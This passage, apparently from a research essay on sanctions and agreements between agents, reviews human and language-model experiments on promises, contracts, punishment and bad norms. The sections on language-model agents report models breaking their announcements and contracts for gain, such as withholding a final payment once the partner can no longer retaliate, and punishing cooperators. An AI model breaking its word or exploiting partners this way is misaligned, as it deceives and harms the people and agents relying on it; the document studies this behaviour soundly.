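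This seems to contradict Charness's earlier experiment in Barcelona, where students readily broke their promises, but those students were playing a prisoner's dilemma, in which someone who keeps a promise can still be cheated. B gives up a known $4 by keeping its word and can't be cheated. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating an honest partner may feel no guilt about cheating a partner who is probably cheating too. If so, guilt can remove the temptation to defect against a cooperator but still leave mutual defection as a second equilibrium.

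Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Jin, Spadaro and Balliet among the evidence that communication is one of the strongest aids to cooperation in social dilemmas. Earlier work in social psychology attributed much of the effect to commitments that people make in discussion and then keep. But much of the evidence comes from repeated play, and communication does not always help. Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013) found that even binding promises in a fixed format did not raise cooperation among strangers who could observe only what their group did as a whole. This recalls the condition that it must be possible to tell who broke a contract.

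How guilty people feel also depends on their partner. In one-shot games without communication, Karpus and colleagues (2021) found that people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a person, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. An agreement that relies on guilt may therefore fail with a machine even if it would hold with a person. However, a 2025 experiment by Niszczota and colleagues found that communication also raised cooperation with language models in one-shot games.

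### Disapproval that takes nothing away

Masclet and colleagues (2003) replicated Fehr and Gächter's experiment and added a version in which the points took no tokens from anyone. Players used these points only to express disapproval, and ten points meant strong disapproval. At first, the points raised contributions about as much as fines did. Their effect then faded, and by the end, groups with fines were contributing more.

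Disapproval alone thus worked as well as a loss, as the people Sarin, Ho and colleagues surveyed had expected. In these fixed groups, however, it did so only for a while. Free-riders may have grown used to the points, which would lower w, the value of good standing in the condition for judgement, w(q − e) ≥ g. They may also have taken the first points as a warning of something worse, such as the others ceasing to contribute, and relaxed when nothing worse came. The second explanation would not apply to agents that meet only once, because they have no future contributions to lose.

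Ellingsen and Johannesson (2008), in *Anticipated Verbal Feedback Induces Altruistic Behavior*, tested the effect of disapproval in a single anonymous meeting. One person divided a sum of money with a stranger, who had no say in the split. In one version, the divider knew beforehand that the stranger could reply with a written message. The message could not change the split.

The share of dividers who gave nothing fell from about 40% to about 20%, and the share who split the money equally rose from about 30% to about 50%. As the dividers must have expected, almost all the strangers who got half praised the divider, and those who got nothing nearly always expressed disapproval, sometimes in strong terms. The strangers gained no money by writing, so they had no selfish reason to send or withhold a verdict.

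Expecting a stranger's praise or blame changed the decision of perhaps one divider in five, with up to half of the money at stake. Another fifth kept everything and accepted the blame. If A and B were drawn from these people, promised praise and threatened blame would deter some defections that nothing else would, but neither agent could safely assume that its partner cared about either. Unlike A and B, the dividers had made no agreement and had nothing to fear from the person they were dealing with. Someone who breaks an explicit agreement might expect harsher words, but might not mind them if they suspect the other of cheating.

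## Do language-model agents keep agreements and carry out sanctions?

Some people keep promises that nobody can enforce, and some pay to punish strangers. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up both habits. But they also follow instructions, and in many experiments they are told to earn as many points as possible.

### Keeping a public promise

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-shot games. They gave each model the rules, an announcement it had supposedly made about its own move, and the announcements of two to four other players, and told it to maximise its payout. The model then chose its actual move in private, with no penalty for breaking its announcement.

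One of the games is a prisoner's dilemma for diners who split a restaurant bill equally. With five diners, each gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. If the others order the cheap dish, a diner who defects by ordering the expensive one raises their own payoff by 3.8, from 3 to 6.8.

Across all six games, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. The rate ranged from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash and hardly changed with group size. Shi and colleagues tested every possible announcement, including announcements to free-ride, so this figure is not the rate at which models broke promises to cooperate. A diner who always ordered the expensive dish would break only the half of its announcements that promised the cheap dish. In a game where players announce a contribution of 0 to 5 tokens, an agent that always gave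 nothing would break five announcements in six.

Models broke their word more often when doing so didn't harm the group. On average, they did so 38% of the time when they could gain at the group's expense, and 73% of the time when they could gain without harming the group. These averages come partly from different games, so they don't prove that the models were holding back to protect the group.

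Whether a broken promise is harmless also depends on whether the other players keep theirs. In one game, players who volunteer get 0 and the others get 1, as long as at least one person volunteers. If nobody does, everyone gets −5. When two players have announced that they will volunteer, one can back out and gain 1 without hurting anyone, but if both back out, everyone gets −5.

The models had not chosen these promises. Shi and colleagues argue that an agent willing to break an assigned promise would probably break its own too. That is plausible, but an agent that writes its own promises can choose to promise only what it intends to do.

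### Keeping a contract to the end

Sajja and colleagues tested the newer models Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer and a caterer carried out one contract over 11 weeks, alternating between payment and delivery, and could not talk to each other. Each model played both roles under 180 ready-made contracts and was told to maximise its own payoff. Its partner was a program that kept the contract until the model broke it.

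The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of these games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer. It typically withheld the last payment after the caterer had delivered everything and could no longer respond by withholding food. Before any breach by the caterer, the model complied on 83% of turns, including those last payments. By breaking contracts this way, it ended with about 6% more than a customer that always complied.

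| Caterer | Contracts it broke first | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 53.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16% | 40.7 |
| A program that complies whenever it can | 3% | 49.0 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned more than the complying program, but Gemini 3.6 Flash earned less, so some of Gemini's breaches may have been mistakes. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, aided by a language model, classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate but only 56% of the caterers'. In one deliberate breach, Claude Opus 5 delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, and then stopped.

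Sajja and colleagues varied the chance that a caterer would be able to fulfil the contract from 55% to 95%. The models broke contracts about equally often across that range, so the difficulty of the contracts does not explain the breaches.

The models responded when the other side cheated. As customers of a caterer that delivered nothing, they stopped paying in at least 89% of the games where they had reason to. As a caterer with a customer that never paid, GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing, while Claude Opus 5 kept supplying food for a while and lost 19.6 on average. But in both roles an agent saves money by no longer dealing with a cheat, whereas A in the running example has to give up a point to carry out its threat.

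### Choosing whom to sanction

All the experiments in which models could pay to sanction each other used repeated play, where sanctions are more likely to benefit the sanctioner than in a one-shot game.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not, then put up to 20 tokens into its group's pool. In the sanctioning group, an agent could spend 1 token to take 3 from another member or to give another member 1. The experimenters shuffled the agents' labels every round, so agents could not reward or punish one another for conduct in earlier rounds. The prompt did not include a goal.

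Four conventional models cooperated well. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed in the original experiment. People used 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas no model used more than 0.88, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. A token spent on punishment changes the target's payoff three times as much as one spent on a reward, so these models favored the weaker sanction. But the conventional models never contributed 5 tokens or fewer, so they had no real free-riders to punish, and their preference for rewards doesn't show how they would treat a defector.

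Models trained to reason at length before answering did worse. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and joined the sanctioning group 28% of the time. In one explanation, it reasoned that it would earn the most by contributing nothing to a group that could not punish it. These are old models, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran two of the five reasoning models only once.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) later found that agents bought punishment in a median of 97% of runs, but found no benefit from it. Models that spent more on punishment tended to have larger falls in contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across eleven models. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change. Falling contributions could also provoke punishment, so the correlation doesn't establish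 which came first.

Such a result can arise when agents punish the wrong players. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) compared six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. Agents could spend 1 token to take 3 from another member, the same rate as in the running example. The last column shows how much more punishment a player received for each extra token it contributed, so a positive number means generous players were punished more.

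| Model size (billions of parameters) | Last-round contribution without punishment | Last-round contribution with punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | – |

Three of the six model sizes mostly punished high contributors, which lowers the payoff from contributing. The largest model punished low contributors, as a sanction should, but its groups did not cooperate more either. Agents that had been punished were hardly more likely to punish others in the next round, so retaliation doesn't explain the punishment of high contributors.

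Teo also gave the same sanction four names: "punishment", "deduction", "fee" and "points". No name consistently produced higher contributions, and Teo concludes that the wording was not the problem. But the wording still affected contributions unpredictably. The 14-billion-parameter model contributed 10.7 in the last round with "punishment" and 5.9 with "points", a larger gap than between having punishment and not having it.

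Teo warns that the choice of targets varied widely across sizes and wordings, and that the software counted any answer it could not read as zero punishment. In addition, none of the contribution prompts printed in the paper mentions the punishment stage. If the agents saw only those prompts, they could not have foreseen punishment when they decided what to contribute. The experiment would then show much about whom the models punish, but little about whether an announced threat would deter them.

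### Writing their own rules

Agents could avoid some of these mistakes by agreeing beforehand on whom to punish. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let groups of six agents, all running the open model GPT-OSS-120B, write their own rules. Every ten rounds, each agent could propose up to two amendments, and the group adopted those that won a majority. They ran the experiment 30 times, ten each in a public goods game, a grid world and a trading game.

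The agents never proposed paying to punish each other in any of the 30 runs. In 29 runs they adopted other penalties, such as a 5% deduction for anyone who contributed too little. These penalties required an authority to collect them, but the simulation had none, so the agents just read the rules and decided whether to comply.

Niranjani and colleagues also used an automated search that wrote rules, tested them in simulated games and kept the best. For the public goods game it found three:

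- Contribute all 10 tokens every round.
- Spend 1 token to punish a player that contributed less than 10 in the previous round.
- Announce every round that you will contribute 10.

This is close to the agreement between A and B, with an announcement, an action and a threatened punishment. The punishment can also exceed the gain from contributing nothing. When all six players are present and the other five contribute fully, a player that gives nothing keeps 10 tokens but receives 2.5 less from the pool, so it gains 7.5. The other five can then take 3 tokens each from it, or 15 in all.

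Groups with these rules scored 0.47 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.6, compared with 0.38 for groups that wrote their own and 0.34 for groups with none. Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of the difference to punishment. But the agents contributed almost everything, so they seldom had anyone to punish. Either the threat deterred them, or they simply followed the first rule.

The agents' failure to propose punishment may be partly due to the set-up. Only the public goods game had an action designed for paying to punish, so only ten runs tested this directly. The prompt that asked agents for amendments did not list that action, although the prompt for the automated search did.

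Agents without any rules probably punished each other. In one version of the game, the pool paid back what the players put in, so contributions could not change the group's total wealth. Groups without rules ended with about 13% less wealth than groups with the rules from the search, and punishment is the most likely cause. This is an inference from the published wealth figures, since Niranjani and colleagues record no conflict in those runs. If it is right, these agents were willing to punish but did not think of agreeing on when to do it.

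### Four mechanisms compared

If designers can't rely on models to punish well, they can change the game instead. Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways to do this, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash.

Besides repetition, reputation and contracts, the researchers tested a mediator, which follows a plan that everyone can see and acts for any player that lets it. In the running example, the mediator could cooperate for A and B if both hand over their decisions, and defect for a player that hands over its decision alone. If both hand over their decisions, each gets 3. If only B does, the mediator defects for B and A gets at most 1. Neither agent has to trust the other or spend a point on punishment.

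The table uses the same scale as before, from 0 (everyone defects) to 100 (everyone cooperates). The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that score best.

| Mechanism | Score with all six models equally common | Score after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation: the partner's own record | 32 | – |
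| Reputation: also the records of its past partners | 23 | – |
| Mediator | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 80 | 100 |

In theory, all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium, although the simpler form of reputation does so only under the weaker standard of Nash equilibrium. In practice, their results differed widely, and the mediator and the contract did better than repetition or reputation. These two are also the only ones that would work in a one-shot encounter, but both need something outside the agents' control to carry out what the agents agreed.

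Models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, as a threat of punishment requires. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with newcomers, so a record of cooperation gave an agent no advantage over having no record.

How well contracts work depends on how well the agents can draft them. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. In a game where one player invests and the other decides whether to share the return, most models managed this only 50% to 67% of the time. Wyse and colleagues had agents negotiate their own binding contracts and also found that models did poorly when the two sides were in unequal positions.

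Tewolde and colleagues did not test a stage in which agents can give up some of their own payoff to punish others, so their scores can't be compared directly with what threatened punishment might achieve.

### Self-interest or confusion?

An agent may break an agreement because it gains by doing so, or because it has misunderstood the game. Announcing a sanction can deter an agent that would break the agreement for gain, but one that has misunderstood the game may not take the sanction into account.

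The more capable models mostly seem to understand the incentives. In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, models that defected in the basic games cooperated when contracts were added, and in both cases they usually explained their choices by citing their own payoffs or what counts as an equilibrium. GPT-4o was an exception, because it sometimes recognised that one action was best but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable".

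Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern. Models rarely missed a chance to gain without harming the group when a game offered only two actions, but they missed more of these chances when they had to work out the best number to choose. When models could make a move that would hurt both themselves and the group, they did so 19% of the time. This looks more like error than selfishness, though some of these moves may have been failed attempts to free-ride.

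It is less clear whether the models noticed that they were breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read the models' explanations for 20,428 broken announcements, and most showed little or no sign of awareness. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model could have noticed without mentioning it.

Confusion is much more common in small models. In the ten-round games of *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Qwen 2.5 7B changed its action after every round in 91.5% of cases when it could not send messages, even in a game where one action is always better. Across four small models, messages reduced the share of rounds in which agents changed their action from 64% to 19%, and both agents chose the cooperative action more often. Messages may have made these models' choices more consistent without making them more committed to an agreement. Teo's agents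 came from the same Qwen 2.5 family, so some of their misdirected punishment may also reflect confusion.

The largest model in Teo's experiment cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, as theory predicts. But it usually kept contributing even when told in the prompt that the round was the last. Teo reports that more capable models in Affonso's benchmark do defect in the last round. Such models may also be better at predicting that a self-interested partner would not punish them afterwards if doing so lowered its own payoff. Greater capability could therefore make threats of such punishment less effective, while making contracts easier to write and follow.

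Models may also misjudge how likely others are to punish. For *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), people read 450 stories in which someone breaks a social norm and recorded how they would expect observers to react. Six models predicted punishment or disapproval where people expected observers to do nothing, and their predictions were less accurate when the observer was less close to the person who broke the norm. An agent with this bias might keep an agreement with a stranger because it wrongly expects to be punished for breaking it.

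### How much depends on the prompt

Shi et al., Sajja et al. and Tewolde et al. all told the models to maximise their own payoffs, so their main results describe agents whose owners give them that goal. But models can also defect without that instruction. Guzman Piedrahita et al. gave o1-mini no goal, and it still contributed little. It behaved much the same when they rewrote the game as a story.

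Sajja and colleagues nevertheless reduced the share of contracts that models broke to between 2.8% and 13.1% with short additions to the prompt. They told some models not to break a contract first, and told others about institutional incentives such as repeated dealings. When they received both additions, the models also lost most of their gains from cheating. As customers they earned about as much as the complying program, and as caterers they earned much less.

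An owner who cares only about profit therefore has a reason to leave such instructions out, and the other side normally can't see whether they are there. The theorem on resolute compliance requires B to know A's plan before accepting the agreement. B would have some of that knowledge if B could inspect A's prompt and check that A was running on it and that the model usually followed it.

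## Can the same sanctions support a bad agreement?

An announced punishment deters an agent from breaking an agreement, good or bad, if it takes away at least as much as the agent would gain by breaking it. In the running example, A and B could agree that both will defect and that each will spend 1 point to take 3 from the other if the other cooperates. If both keep this bad agreement, each gets 1 point. If one breaks it by cooperating, that agent gets 0 − 3 = −3. Neither agent would gain by cooperating alone even without the threat, so the punishment only raises the loss from doing so from 1 point to 4.

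A punishment of 3 can make any combination of actions stable, because no agent gains more than 2 by breaking the agreement.

| Agreed actions | Payoffs (A, B) | Most that either agent gains by breaking the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 2 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0, 5 | 1 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 5, 0 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | Nothing |

In the second row, A does worse than it would with no agreement. Both agents can do even worse. Suppose they agree to defect, throw away 3 of their own points, and punish anyone who doesn't. Each ends with 1 − 3 = −2. An agent that keeps its 3 points loses them to the punishment, so it gains nothing by refusing. No Nash equilibrium can leave an agent with less than −2, because it can always get at least that much by defecting, even if it is punished. Without a sanction stage, the lowest possible equilibrium payoff would be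 1.

### The thermostat example

*Hell is game theory folk theorems*, an online dialogue, gives an extreme example of a bad agreement. A hundred prisoners each have a dial that runs from 30 to 100. The temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the dials, and every prisoner wants it as low as possible. They play forever in ten-second rounds. They all follow a rule to set their dials to 99. If anyone sets a lower number than the rule requires, everyone sets 100 in the next round.

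A prisoner who turns the dial down to 30 for one round lowers the temperature from 99 to 98.31. In the next round it rises to 100, so the prisoner gains 0.69 degrees and then loses 1 degree. A prisoner who stays at 30 in every round fares no better, because the others stay at 100 and the temperature settles at 99.3. Refusing to join in a punishment also counts as a breach. As long as the others follow the rule, no prisoner can gain by breaking it.

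*Folk theorems*, such as Benoit and Krishna's, describe the average payoffs that players can sustain by repeating a game. Each player must get at least what it could guarantee itself if all the others tried to hurt it. A prisoner can guarantee only that the temperature is no higher than 99.3 degrees, so the prisoners could sustain any temperature from 30 up to about that level.

One speaker in the dialogue concludes that adding a way to punish makes more bad equilibria possible without adding good ones. The option to punish lowers what players can guarantee themselves, as it did for A and B, and patient players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can already sustain cooperation by defecting against defectors. A and B can't do this because they meet only once. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium for them only because of the sanction stage, so that stage makes the best joint outcome possible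 as well as the worst.

Requiring threats to be credible doesn't favour good agreements either. Suppose the prisoners play only two rounds, and agree to set their dials to 99 in the first and 30 in the second, but to 100 in the second if anyone disobeys in the first. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it is not subgame-perfect, because every prisoner would do better in the last round by turning the dial down than by carrying out the threat. The agreement between A and B to cooperate is not subgame-perfect either when punishing takes a point from the punisher. Anger, a closing game or a binding contract can make the threat behind that agreement credible, but could also make a threat behind a bad agreement credible.

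### Would anyone agree to it?

Several readers of the dialogue objected that nobody would punish a prisoner for making everyone cooler. The Nash standard doesn't explain how such a rule could arise or account for joint rebellions. If two prisoners keep their dials at 30, the temperature is 98.6 even if the other 98 punish them forever, so both are better off. One commenter recommends the stricter standard that Fligler used, under which no group can gain by changing its plans together.

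A reply, *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, also argues that the 99-degree rule is not robust, and that less extreme rules are harder to escape. The table shows how many prisoners would have to rebel together permanently to be better off, even while all the others punish them.

| Temperature under the rule | Smallest group that gains by rebelling |
|---|---|
| 99 | 2 |
| 98 | 3 |
| 90 | 15 |
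| 80 | 29 |
| 60 | 58 |

A and B are in a better position than the prisoners, because they choose their agreement together and either can refuse it. If refusing leaves an agent with 1 point, neither would accept an agreement to throw points away, and A would not agree to cooperate while B defects. They also have no reason to settle for mutual defection when they could agree on 3 points each. This argument is a good reply to the dialogue as long as both agents can refuse safely.

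If B commits itself before A can object, it can extort cooperation from A while defecting itself, as a resolute agent could. Unequal power has a similar effect. If B can punish A but A can't punish B, mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium, because B would defect. B's punishment can then support only two outcomes: mutual defection, or A cooperating while B defects.

Agents may also inherit an agreement that nobody now alive chose. Suppose everyone in a population defects and punishes cooperators, until some reformers begin to cooperate and punish defectors. Two reformers who meet get 3 points each. When a reformer meets a follower of the old rule, each punishes the other, and the reformer ends with 0 − 1 − 3 = −4. Followers get 1 whomever they meet, so reformers do better only if they make up more than 5/7 of the population. A commenter on the dialogue gives the real example of honour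 killings, in which parents kill their children partly because they expect others to punish them if they don't. Bad rules can also arise by accident, as when some of Vinitsky and colleagues' learning agents settled on planting berries that nobody preferred.

The right to refuse also protects only the parties to the agreement. Two firms may both gladly agree to keep prices high, but their customers have no say.

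### Enforcing a wasteful norm

In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) tested whether people would punish each other for refusing to waste money. Groups of four students in Melbourne played 20 rounds of a public goods game. Each unit a student contributed paid 0.2 units to each member, or 0.8 in total, so the group would have earned the most if nobody had contributed.

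In a game where contributions harmed the group as a whole, students who could spend 1 unit to take 3 from another member contributed an average of 3.4 units per round, out of a possible 20, compared with 0.7 for students who could not punish. The extra contributions alone left each student 10.8 units worse off over the game. In another version, where contributions neither helped nor harmed the group, students contributed 5.6 units with punishment and 1.6 without.

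Most of the punishment came from high contributors and fell on low ones. To find out why, Abbink and colleagues showed the rules of the wasteful game to 115 other people and paid them to guess how most of the others would judge each contribution. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate. Abbink and colleagues suggest that people were following a simple rule of fairness or generosity without considering its consequences. Such a rule makes sense in most situations, where contributing does some good.

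The students could not talk to each other, so they had no chance to agree that nobody should contribute. The experiment shows how an inherited norm can do harm, but it gives little evidence of what people would choose together. The norm was also fairly weak, since average contributions stayed far below the maximum.

Rewards can also support waste. In *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions*, Kamijo, Kira and Nitta (2020) found that people made more of these inefficient contributions when they could reward each other.

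### Punishing people who cooperate

In the usual public goods game, where contributions help the group, some people punish those who give the most. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter studied this in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten periods, and each student could spend 1 token to take 3 from another. Herrmann and colleagues define *antisocial punishment* as punishing someone who gave at least as much as the punisher did. The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in seven of the cities.

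| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, punishment did not significantly change contributions. People punished free-riders to a fairly similar extent everywhere, but antisocial punishment varied widely, and people contributed less in cities with more of it (rank correlation −0.90). The deterrence condition implies this pattern. If A takes 3 points from B for defecting and 2 for cooperating, B loses only 1 more point to punishment by defecting, which is less than the 2 points B gains from it.

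Revenge probably explains much of this. In most cities, people who had been punished in one period punished high contributors more in the next. They didn't know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. Revenge isn't possible in the running example, but other motives that Herrmann and colleagues mention could still apply, such as wanting to finish ahead of others or resenting people who seem too virtuous.

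Antisocial punishment was also heavier in countries with a weaker rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion and fare-dodging. *Punishment: one tool, many uses* (Raihani and Bshary, 2019) cites a meta-analysis of 18 societies in which punishment raised cooperation more where trust was high. The meta-analysis also found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published, so the average benefit of punishment may be smaller than the literature suggests.

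The effect of punishment also depends on the game. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran experiments in Southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is common. It again undermined cooperation in the usual game. But when the smallest contribution determined the group's outcome, the chance to punish substantially raised contributions and welfare, and people punished less.

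### Pointless rules as practice

Some rules do no direct good but may make useful rules easier to learn. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities tested this with reinforcement learners in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). They put eight agents at a time in a world with berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous, and a hundred steps after an agent ate one, later berries became worth only 1 point to it. The delay made it hard for agents to learn which berry had harmed them.

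One condition had no rules. In a second, an agent that ate a poisonous berry was marked by a change of colour that only the other agents could see. They could then earn 15 points by zapping it, and the zapped agent lost 35. A third condition kept this rule and added a "silly rule" that also marked agents for eating a particular harmless berry. An agent that zapped an unmarked one lost 20 points, and its victim lost 35.

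An agent can gain at most 4 points by eating the harmless berry, so about a one-in-nine chance of being zapped is enough to deter it. Both rules therefore met the deterrence condition easily, even though one of them protected nobody.

An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), reports that without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. They did learn when there was a rule against it, and adding the silly rule further reduced the time they spent poisoned. The agents first learned to zap marked agents, and only then learned to avoid the forbidden berries. The silly rule gave them more practice at zapping, which is a skill that works for any rule, whereas each agent has to learn separately which berries to avoid.

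The silly rule increased the group's total reward only in the middle of training. Later, the losses from enforcing and obeying it may have offset the benefit. The experimenters also chose the rules and rewarded correct punishment, so the study doesn't show that agents would invent useful practice rules. A and B could benefit from such practice only if it happened before they met, because a single encounter is too short to learn from.

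### When agents disagree about what is fair

Two agents may both want a good agreement but disagree about which one to choose. Suppose A and B can share a job in two ways. One gives A 6 points and B 2, and the other gives them 3 each. A's owner wants the largest total, so A follows the first plan. B's owner wants the worse-off agent to do as well as possible, so B follows the second. Without sanctions, each would get 1 point because they followed different plans. If each treats the other as a defector and punishes it, each ends with 1 − 1 − 3 = −3.

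Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study this problem in agents that different owners train separately. They use *welfare function* to mean a rule for ranking outcomes, such as "largest total" or "best for the worse-off agent". Their main algorithm trains an agent to cooperate in the way that maximises its welfare function, and to punish partners that defect from that form of cooperation.

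In repeated games with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents generally cooperated. In games with several, they did slightly worse when they had the same welfare function and much worse when they had different ones. One of these games involved collecting coins, and the best joint strategy benefited one player more than the other. A player concerned with equality would sometimes take a coin for itself to reduce the inequality. The algorithm classified some of these actions as defection and punished them.

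Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a list of acceptable welfare functions. Before punishing its partner, an agent checked whether the partner was just following a different welfare function, and if so, it picked again from its own list. In the simpler of the two games, agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common. But a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up following the stubborn agent's preferred welfare function, so owners have some reason to make their agents stubborn.

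These agents had many rounds to adjust, but A and B have to settle the matter before they act, by agreeing on a plan and not just on the word "cooperate". If the game treats both players alike, they can toss a coin to decide who gets the better deal, as any impartial welfare function would recommend. When their positions differ, as in the job example, there may be no such obvious compromise.

### What mistakes cost

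Even agents that agree on what counts as a breach will sometimes punish an agent that cooperated. Suppose A and B both cooperate, but each has a 5% chance of mistaking the other for a defector, and both are bound to punish any defection they think they see. Each then loses an average of 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 points from being punished and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 from punishing. They average 2.8 points instead of 3, and at least one of them wrongly punishes the other in nearly one encounter in ten.

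That loss is small compared with the 2 points each gains over mutual defection, but it can grow quickly in larger groups. The table assumes that cooperation is still worth 2 points to each member, and that everyone watches everyone else and punishes independently.

| Agents in the group | Average loss per agent from mistakes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 11 | 2.0 |

In a group of 11, mistakes cancel the whole benefit of cooperating. If the members instead share the punishment, taking a total of only 3 points from a defector, the average loss stays at 0.2 for any group size.

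Harsher threats also increase the losses from mistakes. Spending 2 points to take 6 doubles the average loss for A and B to 0.4, although a threat of this size also makes the agreement easier to trust. A punishment just above 2.1 would still deter defection and reduce the loss to about 0.14. A fine transferred to the other agent, as under a binding contract, avoids the loss altogether.

In one respect, agents that meet once are better off than agents that meet repeatedly, because the harm from a mistake ends when they part. In repeated play under grim trigger, a single mistake ends cooperation for good, and at this error rate that would happen after about ten rounds on average.

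These figures are for random mistakes. If A and B understand the agreement differently, they may make the same mistake every time. Both could then cooperate as they understood it, punish each other anyway and end with 3 − 1 − 3 = −1 each. That is 2 points less than each would get if both defected and neither could punish.
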